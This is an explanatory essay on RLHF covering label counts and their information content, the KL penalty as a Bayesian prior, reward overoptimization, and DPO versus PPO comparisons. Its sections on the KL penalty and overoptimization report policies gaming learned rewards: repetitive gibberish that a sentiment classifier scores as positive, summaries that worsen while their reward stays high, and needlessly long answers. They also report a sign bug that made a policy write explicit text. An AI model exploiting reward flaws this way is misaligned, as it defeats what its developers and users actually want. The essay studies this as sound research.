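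The totals may also include more labels than the tasks required. For the style tasks, the researchers tried several amounts and found that results got worse only below 5,000 labels, so that figure is close to the number required, unlike Meta's 1.4 million. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after noticing that its fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones people wrote, and decided to put more effort into comparisons. Its reward models were still becoming more accurate with more data when the project ended, so additional labels were still useful even after pretraining.

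Other recent reward models use far fewer labels. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one trained on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from two public datasets of annotated preferences. The developers generated further pairs that nobody had to judge. In one approach, they gave a strong model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, which produced a fluent but bad answer to the original. They could then pair that answer with a good one from a weaker model.

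Machine labels make the comparison even harder, because the models that supply them are also pretrained. *Constitutional AI* used a model to label all 182,831 of its harmlessness comparisons, guided by only 16 human-written principles.

Liu and colleagues relied more on people. In the first stage, annotators verified pairs using search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled similar pairs, using the human-verified ones as examples. Eight rounds produced about 1 million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked tens of millions of public pairs with no further human labeling.

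The resulting labels partly made up for a smaller network. The smallest of the new reward models, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 on seven tests, while the company's earlier model, with 27 billion, averaged 71.2. The small model also started from a newer language model, so the labels may not be the only reason it scored nearly as well.

### How much information the labels contain

Information is a more uniform measure than the number of labels. A judgment with N possible outcomes provides at most log₂ N bits. Nine answers can be ordered in 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 ways, so ranking them provides at most log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5 bits. This is about half of what 36 independent comparisons could provide, because some results follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C.

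If all 33,000 of InstructGPT's rankings covered nine answers, they would contain at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. If they all covered four, the limit would be 19 kilobytes. The next table applies the same calculation to other projects, counting only the part of each judgment used in training.

| Project | Labels | Most bits per label | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot task, 2017 | 700 | 1.6 (either clip, or a tie) | 140 bytes |
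| One Atari game, 2017 | 5,500 | 1.6 | 1.1 kilobytes |
| One writing style, 2019 | 5,000 | 2 (one of four) | 1.3 kilobytes |
| Summaries, 2019 | 60,000 | 2 | 15 kilobytes |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | 1 (one of two) | 8.1 kilobytes |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,000 | 18.5 | 76 kilobytes |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 1,418,091 | 3 (one of two, with four strengths of preference) | 532 kilobytes |

By this measure, the GPT-2 model that mostly copied had potentially received more information than the much better summarization models of 2020.

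The labels contain less useful information than these limits because people disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time. If they shared an underlying preference and each made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would have been right about 84 percent of the time, and a single comparison would provide about 0.36 bits about that preference. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person making comparisons provides only a few hundred bits per hour.

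Seventy-six kilobytes is about 13,000 words of plain text, so InstructGPT's rankings could have contained at most a tiny part of the grammar, facts and programming knowledge that the model used. This is strong evidence that most of that knowledge came from pretraining.

But the robot results show that a small amount of information doesn't mean a small contribution. About 140 bytes of human judgments were enough to teach a robot task with no pretraining. The labels specified the goal, and one bit can determine whether a robot runs left or right. The policy acquired the skill through practice in a simulator, which lasted 50 million steps for the Atari policies. Language models get much of their skill from pretraining instead, but they still need some way to learn the goal.

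### What a fair test would hold fixed

To find out how many labels pretraining saves, researchers would have to vary only the pretraining and keep the same task, labelers, type of judgment, label timing and standard for success.

Researchers could, for example, save copies of a language model at several points during pretraining, including one from before it began. They could turn each copy into a reward model and count how many human comparisons it needed to correctly predict 70 percent of people's choices between new summaries. A single fully trained model would write all the summaries, because labelers couldn't meaningfully compare the gibberish an untrained one would produce. Researchers could then train copies of the same policy against the different reward models and test whether people noticed any difference in the results.

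Stiennon and colleagues' comparison of reward models of different sizes is fairly close to a test of pretraining's effect, but it didn't vary the amount of pretraining.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that he and Alec Radford built an early RLHF prototype in mid-2017 with weaker language models based on LSTMs, a type of network used before transformers. It didn't look promising enough to scale up. Two years later, OpenAI got good results on style with GPT-2 and 5,000 labels. This suggests that RLHF for language needed better pretrained models, but the evidence is weak because Christiano gives no measurements and other things had also changed.

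### What the 2017 bet contributed

Christiano's essay also gives a reason to care about label counts apart from whether pretraining or reward modeling deserves more credit. He writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, as did many researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He argues that much earlier alignment work addressed only parts of the problem that RLHF solves, and that a lot of it was necessary only if RLHF needed far too many samples to be practical.

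He had considered using simulated feedback for the 2017 project, which would have shown that the number of labels needed was practical. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that results with real people would be more convincing. The researchers estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computation for a game cost about $25. Reducing the number of labels much further would have saved little money.

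These results resolved the objection about cost only for tasks with fairly simple goals. The true rewards in the robot tasks were quadratic formulas, and the researchers acknowledged that a simpler method could have learned them. Nobody knew whether a goal as broad as helpfulness would also take an affordable number of labels until people tried RLHF on language models, and the answer may well have depended on pretraining. Christiano's argument therefore needed both the 2017 method and the later models.

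The argument also applies only to the number of labels. Christiano expected RLHF to have more fundamental problems, such as people's difficulty in evaluating the consequences of an AI system's actions. More judgments of the same kind would not solve that difficulty, just as more labels probably would not have stopped GPT-2 from copying.

Still, the 2017 project produced several important results without a language model. Its main contribution was to make earlier methods for learning from preferences work with deep networks on much harder tasks. The researchers showed that a reward model could replace people during nearly all of training, with human feedback on less than 1 percent of the policy's interactions. On the robot tasks, they found that predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores. They also taught the backflip without a demonstration or a written reward.

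A problem like the Pong failure later arose in training chat assistants. As a policy improves, it starts to produce outputs that its reward model has not learned to judge. Bai and colleagues and Meta's Llama 2 team both responded by collecting new comparisons of outputs from their latest models and retraining their reward models roughly every week.

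## What the KL penalty shows about the pretrained model's share

When a reward model scores unfamiliar outputs inaccurately, one remedy is to collect new comparisons. Another is the KL penalty, which makes the policy less likely to produce such outputs.

The KL penalty seems to support the view that pretraining contributed more than reward modeling. If RLHF works only when the penalty keeps the policy close to a pretrained model, then most of the policy's behavior may come from that model. Whether this follows depends on how much the policy can change despite the penalty, and on why developers need the penalty.

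### The best policy under a KL penalty

For each answer y to a prompt x, developers subtract this amount from the reward model's score:

β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The symbols mean the same as in the DPO formula, and β now sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes an answer twice as probable as the reference model does, the logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Averaging this logarithm over the policy's own answers gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

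For a single prompt, training therefore tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where each sum runs over all possible answers. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The products in square brackets don't generally add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities, π\*, and the quantity to maximize becomes

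β ln Z − β KL(π, π\*)

The policy has no effect on β ln Z, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when the policy equals π\*:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best policy is thus a reweighted version of the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives only three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
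|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e³ (1, 2.72 and 20.1), which gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201. Dividing by their total of 1.345 gives the probabilities in the table. At β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 403, and answer C goes from the least likely answer to the most likely. The KL divergence is 0.33 nats at β = 1 and 2.84 nats at β = 0.5.

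On a log scale, the contributions of the reference model and the reward add. The reference model favors A over C by ln(0.90/0.01), or 4.5. The reward favors C over A by 3/β, which is 3 at β = 1 and 6 at β = 0.5. The reference model therefore has the larger effect at β = 1 and the reward at β = 0.5, although neither has changed. For this kind of training, the credit can be divided cleanly between the two, but the division depends on β, which the developer chooses.

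If the reference model gave C a probability of exactly zero, no reward could raise it, because any multiple of zero is zero. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion is still very unlikely after that probability is multiplied by 403.

The formula describes the goal of training, which real training may not reach. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* compares trained policies with the best policy on a task with a known reward, where researchers could estimate the best policy by reweighting many samples. After training on two million sampled continuations, as many as in the main experiments, PPO's policies still earned noticeably less reward than the best policy at the same KL divergence. More training closed most of the gap.

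### The reference model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula in a way that gives pretraining a definite role. Bayesian inference starts with prior probabilities for several possibilities, multiplies each by how well that possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In RLHF, the reference model supplies the prior and exp(r/β) serves as the evidence.

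The example above can also be read as a Bayesian calculation. Only differences between rewards matter, so subtracting 3 from each reward doesn't change the result. At β = 1, the multipliers for A, B and C become 0.05, 0.14 and 1. Suppose these are the chances that a person would accept each answer. Of 1,000 samples from the reference model, about 900 would be A, 90 would be B and 10 would be C, and the person would accept about 45, 12 and 10 of them. The shares among the accepted answers are 67, 18 and 15 percent, as in the table. Training with a KL penalty thus pushes the policy to match the reference model's output after somebody has filtered it.

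Interpreting the pretrained model as a prior doesn't show that it contributed most to the final model's behavior. Strong enough evidence can outweigh any prior probability except zero, and the KL coefficient β sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximization does not explain RLHF's success. They note that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty makes language models degenerate, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that success depends on matching the target distribution. This may be right about the algorithm, but it doesn't reduce the reward's contribution, because the reward helps define that distribution. Without it, the target would be the reference model itself, and training would leave the policy unchanged.

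The prior can also contain human preferences before RLHF begins. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's doctoral thesis, reports experiments that used preference scores during pretraining. This was often more effective than adding the feedback only during fine-tuning. For a model trained this way, even a complete account of what came from the prior would not separate the effects of pretraining from those of human feedback.

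### What happens without the penalty

Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer, or divides its probability among answers that tie for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They emphasize that it would happen even if the reward perfectly matched human preferences, because ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward variety. One excellent answer may be enough for a translation, but most people would not want a model that tells the same story every time it gets the same request.

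*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* includes samples from a policy trained without the KL penalty. The policy had to continue passages from books, and its reward came from a small classifier trained to recognize positive Amazon product reviews. It produced the same continuation for three unrelated passages: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier assigned such text a 99.97 percent probability of being positive.

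When the researchers replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, the policy produced more varied gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Rewarding variety alone was therefore not enough, and training needed something that favored natural language.

The same researchers used the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in their tasks with human judgments, where labelers judged only style. They describe the penalty as an important part of the task's definition.

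The classifier experiment is the best evidence for inferring pretraining's share from the KL penalty. Without a penalty keeping the policy close to the language model, training on a learned reward destroyed the language, and restoring the penalty made the reward useful. The evidence is limited because the classifier had only six layers and was trained on reviews rather than on comparisons of the policy's outputs. Its training data probably contained nothing like the gibberish the policy produced.

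### Overoptimization

A reward model trained on human comparisons can fail in a similar way. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit posters. People liked the summaries more after light optimization, but further optimization made the summaries worse while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

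Some of these policies had moved very far from their starting point. The researchers printed samples from one with a KL divergence of 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, that would be about 5 nats per token, enough to make a typical token more than a hundred times as probable as before.

Measuring this pattern precisely with people would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of the pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against those. They could then check the gold score as often as they liked.

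They used both PPO and best-of-n. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Suppose a fraction u of the reference model's answers score lower than a particular answer. Choosing the best of n samples makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as probable, because all the other n − 1 samples must score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives

KL ≈ ln n − (n − 1)/n

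The KL divergence is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 samples, 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. It grows slowly because each extra nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed simple formulas. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that they fitted separately for each method, the improvement over the initial policy was

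- d(a − b d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b ln d) for PPO

Both formulas describe a score that rises and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = a/(2b). The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Random errors in the reward model can explain part of the shortfall, since choosing answers with high scores partly means choosing answers whose scores are too high by chance. But under the researchers' assumptions, these errors would slow the improvement without reversing it. They attribute the decline mainly to policies producing answers unlike those the reward model had learned to score. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies give very long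 answers when short ones would have been better.

Skipping the reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, the formula fitted well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Policies with a small KL budget also relied more on simple features such as length, so staying close to the reference model does not guarantee that a policy learns the intended preferences from the comparisons.

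### How much can change within ten nats

Using the KL penalty as evidence of pretraining's share assumes that a policy under the penalty doesn't change much. In the GPT-2 style experiments, the researchers adjusted the penalty coefficient β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, because runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences. They raised β by up to 2 percent at each update if the policy had moved too far, and lowered it if the policy hadn't moved far enough. Their targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive writing.

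A KL divergence of 10 nats is large in one sense, because it corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model gives a certain kind of answer once in 22,000 attempts, then a policy that gives only answers of that kind, in the same proportions as the reference model, has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from it. For a kind of answer that the reference model gives once in about 400 attempts, the divergence would be 6 nats.

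But each continuation had 24 tokens, so 10 nats averages only 0.42 nats per token. A typical token in the policy's text was therefore about 1.5 times as probable as it was under the reference model. Nearly every word would have been plausible under the reference model, yet that model would hardly ever have produced the whole passage. Pretraining could therefore have made the plausible words available, with the reward leading the policy to choose an unusual combination of them.

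Fixed penalties can allow even larger changes. For summaries, the researchers set β to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, after scaling the rewards of the original model's outputs to have a standard deviation of 1. Under the formula for the best policy, a reward advantage of one standard deviation multiplies an answer's odds by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for news and 300 trillion for Reddit. Actual training would fall short of this, but the reference model clearly could not rule out ordinary answers with a high reward.

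The number of nats is also a poor measure of how much a change matters to people. Suppose a reference model refuses a dangerous request half the time. A policy that always refuses, and keeps the relative frequencies of the reference model's different refusals, has moved only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Most developers would consider that a major improvement. A policy could also move many nats by changing its favorite synonyms without getting any better or worse. Gao and colleagues make the same general point and warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. PPO moved much further than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization.

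A bug in the GPT-2 experiments is probably the clearest demonstration that a policy can stay close to natural language and still take its direction from the reward. The bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the policy tied to fluent text. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the policy learned to write only those, even when the passage it was continuing was innocent. Pretraining supplied the fluency in both the intended and reversed runs, and the reward determined whether the text was cheerful or obscene.

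### What the penalty protects

Most of these projects used a reference model that had already been trained beyond the base model. Stiennon and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues measured the KL divergence from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Even the GPT-2 style experiments used a reference model with extra training on books. A policy close to an SFT model owes some of its behavior to contractors' demonstrations, and its distance from the SFT model doesn't measure how far those demonstrations had already moved the SFT model from the base model.

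For example, a base model might answer a question politely and directly once in 100 attempts, and an SFT model might do so every time. If RLHF then changes little, the final policy will be close to its reference, the SFT model, but much of its politeness will have come from the demonstrations. The KL penalty would preserve that politeness along with everything the SFT model had kept from pretraining.

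Ouyang and colleagues also tried using the original GPT-3 as the reference model for InstructGPT. They report similar results, so the choice of reference model may not have mattered much in practice. But they mention this only briefly, while discussing how to prevent losses on standard language tests, and they don't say whether contractors noticed any difference.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that PPO lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, two tests of reading comprehension, and that raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, never fully restored them. Raising β also reduced the reward substantially. These results cast doubt on the penalty as a way of preserving pretrained abilities, because a stronger penalty should have restored the scores if it mainly preserved what the model had learned in pretraining.

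The pretraining text that they mixed into the PPO stage worked better. It adds a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for predicting that text:

average of [ reward − KL penalty ] + γ × average of ln π(pretraining text)

With a suitable value of γ, the performance losses on both tests disappeared and the reward fell very little. But the final InstructGPT models still trailed GPT-3 on both tests.

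One likely reason for the difference is that the KL penalty applies only to the policy's answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which all came from OpenAI's customers. Pretraining text covers far more subjects and kinds of writing. A policy's other abilities could deteriorate without increasing the penalty, as long as it stayed close to its reference model on customers' requests.

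These results also support the importance of pretraining, because InstructGPT needed its pretrained abilities and the researchers had to keep training on pretraining text to preserve them. This training protected those abilities better than the KL penalty did, so the use of a KL penalty in RLHF is weak evidence of how much the final model depends on them.

### Whether the penalty mainly corrects for reward errors

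Developers may need the KL penalty because their reward models are unreliable, however valuable pretraining is. If so, better reward models should allow policies to move further from the reference model, and some training should succeed without a penalty.

Gao and colleagues compared KL penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the penalty used in training. A penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the training early would have done. At a given distance, the penalty raised the score from the imperfect reward model but did not measurably improve the gold score. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other PPO experiments.

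These policies improved before they got worse, even though their rewards were learned. A learned reward can therefore be useful without an explicit KL penalty if developers stop training in time. The gibberish in the earlier GPT-2 experiment may have come mainly from training too long against a weak reward.

Pretraining still influenced the policies trained without the penalty. Every policy started as a GPT-3-style model with supervised fine-tuning, and stopping early left it fairly close to that starting point. PPO also limits how much a policy can change in each update, which slows its movement away from the initial model. Gao and colleagues caution that their result could be sensitive to the training settings.

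Other parts of their experiment fit the idea that reward errors set the limit. Reward models that were larger or trained on more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both reached their best scores at almost the same KL divergence. The safe distance thus seemed to depend more on the reward model than on the policy's pretraining, although the researchers tested only two policy sizes.

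Their PPO formula also suggests how much retraining the reward model could help. Suppose developers divide the training into k equal rounds and collect new comparisons before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances in each round add up, the total improvement is

d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

The peak then comes at k times the original distance, so with four rounds the policy could move four times as far, measured by d, before its quality began to fall. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when k is large enough. But it shows how fresh human judgments could let the policy move further from the pretrained model, so the need to stay close may not be permanent.

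*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) makes the connection to human judgments more explicit. In its mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy can move up to K nats and learn from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The improvement in true reward can't exceed

σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

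The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If p were 1, the second would be 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Increasing the KL budget beyond 7.1 nats would not raise the limit with 600 comparisons, but with 300,000 it would, up to 13.3 nats. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons would raise the highest possible improvement by about 37 percent if the KL budget were at least 13.3 nats.

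The square root also follows from the formula for the best policy. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, multiplying by exp(r/β) moves the curve up by σ²/β, and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). The improvement is therefore σ√(2 KL), so doubling it requires four times the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues listed a similar pattern in Anthropic's experiments as something their Bayesian account did not yet explain. The bell curve may be a simple explanation, though real rewards need not follow one exactly.

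The 2026 experiments, like Gao and colleagues', used a large reward model to supply the true rewards and trained smaller ones on its labels. The researchers then selected answers using best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. They also applied the exponential reweighting formula directly to pools of 8,192 sampled answers. In both cases, the highest true reward they reached grew roughly with the square root of ln M. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

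For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the general pattern of slow growth. The experiments also involved no policy training and no human judgments. The results are good evidence that more preference data makes a larger KL budget useful, but PPO might use that budget less efficiently than direct selection does.

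All of these experiments used learned rewards, which can become less accurate as the policy moves away from its reference model. A reward from a program that reliably checks answers does not have this problem, so there is less reason to use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model. If a run on checkable mathematics problems succeeded without the penalty, that would not show that developers could safely omit it when optimizing for helpfulness. It also would not show that pretraining mattered less, because the policy would still have started from a pretrained model.

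The KL penalty would still serve a purpose even with a perfect reward. A policy that maximized the reward could still collapse onto a few answers, and a program that checks only whether an answer is correct gives no extra reward for clear or varied explanations. Developers would have to add those qualities to the reward or keep relying on a reference model to supply them.

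## Demonstrations against preferences on the same pretrained model

A more direct way to measure a reward model's contribution is to train copies of one pretrained model with and without a reward model, then compare their answers to the same prompts. Because the copies share a base model, better pretraining cannot explain a win, as it could in LIMA's comparisons with commercial products. The copies should also be trained on the same prompts, which InstructGPT and its supervised baseline were not.

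Unequal spending can also make a comparison unfair. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair supervised baseline for their work on summaries would have needed as many hours of careful writing as their labelers spent on comparisons, and the researchers couldn't afford that. Their results show that training on careful judgments worked better than training on Reddit users' free summaries, but not how well careful demonstrations would have worked for the same money.

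### Many assistants from one base model

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained several assistants from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 demonstrations, then sampled pairs of answers from the resulting SFT model for another 10,000 instructions. Crowd workers chose the better answer in each pair, for about $3,000 in total. PPO also used 20,000 unlabeled instructions. In the final test, people compared each assistant's answers to 805 instructions with those from text-davinci-003.

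The researchers also ran a cheaper simulation, with language models replacing the crowd workers in both training and testing. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each assistant won. The standard errors are all below 2 points.

| Training | Judged by people | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3 | 36.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7 | 39.2 |
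| SFT on 10,000, then on the preferred answer from each pair | 37.9 | 36.6 |
| SFT on 10,000, then DPO | Not tested | 46.8 |
| SFT on 10,000, then SFT on the reward model's favorite answers | 45.7 | 41.9 |
| SFT on 10,000, with best-of-1,024 | 50.7 | 45.0 |
| SFT on 10,000, then PPO | 55.1 | 46.8 |

Demonstrations account for most of the improvement over the base model. On a Bradley-Terry scale estimated from people's choices, the first 10,000 demonstrations raised the model's score by about 2.4, and the reward model and PPO added another 0.4. The reward model's share of the total gain is therefore about 15 percent, compared with somewhat more than half in the same calculation for InstructGPT.

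One likely reason for the difference is that AlpacaFarm's demonstrations were written by text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. AlpacaFarm's SFT models therefore benefited indirectly from earlier human comparisons, whereas InstructGPT's SFT model imitated demonstrations written by human contractors.

Text-davinci-003 was also the opponent in the test, so a perfect copy of it would win half the time, a natural ceiling for imitation. PPO won more than half, while additional demonstrations did not bring imitation any closer to 50 percent. In this experiment, 10,000 comparisons were more useful than 42,000 extra demonstrations. But the extra demonstrations all came from the same model, and better ones might have helped more.

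The gain also depended on who made the comparisons. To imitate the inconsistency of real people, the simulation used 13 different model judges and reversed a quarter of their choices at random. In human evaluations, a PPO model trained on these judgments won 43 percent of the time, no better than the SFT model. PPO won 50 percent of the time when trained on consistent judgments from GPT-4, and 55 percent when trained on human judgments.

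### Equal budgets for demonstrations and comparisons

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came much closer to the missing baseline. They varied the share of demonstrations from none to all at several fixed totals of up to 20,000 training examples. The rest were comparisons, which they used for DPO. The four tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, and solving grade-school math problems. The main base models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the study took more than 1,000 training runs.

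With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons did better, often one with more comparisons. On summaries, helpfulness and math, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) worked about as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). The extra demonstrations therefore seem to have added very little.

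The first few demonstrations were much more valuable. The base Llama model often answered math problems with a single word or phrase, even when instructed to work step by step. Training it directly on 10,000 comparisons made it more likely to show some steps, but it did not learn the required format or become much more accurate. Spending a tenth of the same budget on demonstrations first fixed the format and substantially raised accuracy. Comparisons work best when the model already gives roughly the right kind of answer.

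Counting examples ignores any difference in price between demonstrations and comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues paid GPT-4o about $0.0023 per math demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. For human work, they found prices of $0.50 to $1 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 for math and instruction following. After some initial demonstrations, comparisons were usually the better purchase, unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper.

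*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers don't need to find the best mixture exactly. The study tested newer models with up to 14 billion parameters on the same four kinds of task, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. For most tasks, between 55 and 75 percent of the range of possible mixtures achieved at least 90 percent of the best score.

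The researchers found a similar pattern with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each prompt and favors those that score well relative to the others, so the pattern is not specific to DPO. It also held when demonstrations cost up to ten times as much as comparisons, although that analysis excluded mixtures with no demonstrations because those mixtures consistently did worse.

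However, a 10 percent tolerance is wide. If the best score is 80, a mixture that scores 72 still qualifies, and 8 points is as much as preference training adds on many tests. The acceptable range generally widened with model size, but Wang and colleagues caution that this may be partly because larger models score higher, and 10 percent of a higher score is more points. They also graded summaries with ROUGE-L, and ROUGE predicted human preferences poorly in the original summarization work.

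These studies largely support buying comparisons even when a developer could spend the money on demonstrations. They do not fully resolve what Stiennon and colleagues left untested. The demonstrations for summarization still came from Reddit users, so neither study compared expert judgments of summaries with equally expensive expert writing. Most of the training also used DPO, so it provides little evidence about the value of a separate reward model.

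### Comparisons, reward models and fresh samples

RLHF with PPO combines comparisons, a separate reward model, and training on the policy's own fresh samples, and people often credit them together. DPO uses only the comparisons. If DPO matched PPO with the same base model and comparisons, the comparisons would explain the improvement over SFT, and the separate reward model would be one way of using them. Such a match would not show that pretraining caused the improvement, because DPO learns from the same comparisons.

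DPO and PPO tied in AlpacaFarm's simulation, but Dubois and colleagues never tested DPO with people. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares the two methods more broadly, and its experiments produced the step-by-step gains in Lambert's *RLHF roundup*. Ivison, Wang and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model from the Allen Institute for AI based on Llama 2, and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO's average score was higher than DPO's with each of five preference datasets, but the mean difference was only 0.7 points.

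As in the roundup, the choice of preference data mattered more. Ivison and colleagues trained the same SFT model with DPO on 14 sets of comparisons, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The SFT model scored 56.8 before this training, so some sets made it worse. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, reduced the safety score from 91.8 to as low as 58.1. The best set was UltraFeedback, in which a language model rated several qualities of each answer separately. It improved the average more than three times as much as the best set of human judgments, so most of the gain from the "human feedback" stage of this pipeline came from a model's ratings.

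PPO's small advantage over DPO could come from the separate reward model, from fresh samples, or from both. In AlpacaFarm, the comparisons were between answers from the same SFT model that was then trained, so DPO was learning from data close to the policy's own samples. The Tülu 2 datasets contained answers from many other sources. This difference may explain why DPO tied with PPO in AlpacaFarm but trailed slightly in the Tülu 2 study. The rewards were also learned from different data, so the two studies can't establish the cause of PPO's advantage.

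Swamy and colleagues used a reward model to rank fresh samples for DPO. This kept the optimization method fixed but introduced the reward model and the samples together. A cleaner test would separate their effects by having people or a fixed judge label equally fresh samples for both DPO and a reward model.

Best-of-n sampling measures how much the reward model helps without reinforcement learning. In AlpacaFarm, selecting answers with the reward model raised the human win rate by 6.4 points, and PPO did 4.4 points better than that. Fine-tuning on the answers the reward model scored highest raised the win rate by only 1.4 points. Fine-tuning only on the answers people preferred made the model worse. The contrast between good and bad answers therefore seems to be an important part of what comparisons provide.

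Selection can do as well as reinforcement learning, or better. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and PPO produced summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average reward. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained summarization models from LLaMA 7B on the same Reddit data. With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 did better than PPO, which did better than SFT. The order was the same on news articles, which none of the models had trained on.

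All three methods did worse on news than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8 to 71.6 percent, and people also agree less about news summaries. Kirk and colleagues therefore attributed nearly all of best-of-16's decline to the SFT model, which wrote fewer good candidates for the reward model to select from.

PPO did have an advantage on harder instructions. Kirk and colleagues tested AlpacaFarm's SFT and PPO models on requests with several connected steps, unlike the instructions used in training. PPO's performance fell much less than SFT's. PPO also did better than best-of-16 on every set of instructions they tried. Since these were AlpacaFarm's own models, the result extends that study to new prompts but does not independently confirm it.

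The improvement in quality came with a loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts and measured how much their wording and meaning differed. PPO's summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT's. Across different posts, PPO's summaries were also slightly less varied than SFT's, while best-of-16's were about as varied as SFT's or more so. Because best-of-16 used the same reward model, the loss across posts probably comes from the way PPO optimizes against that model rather than from the model alone.

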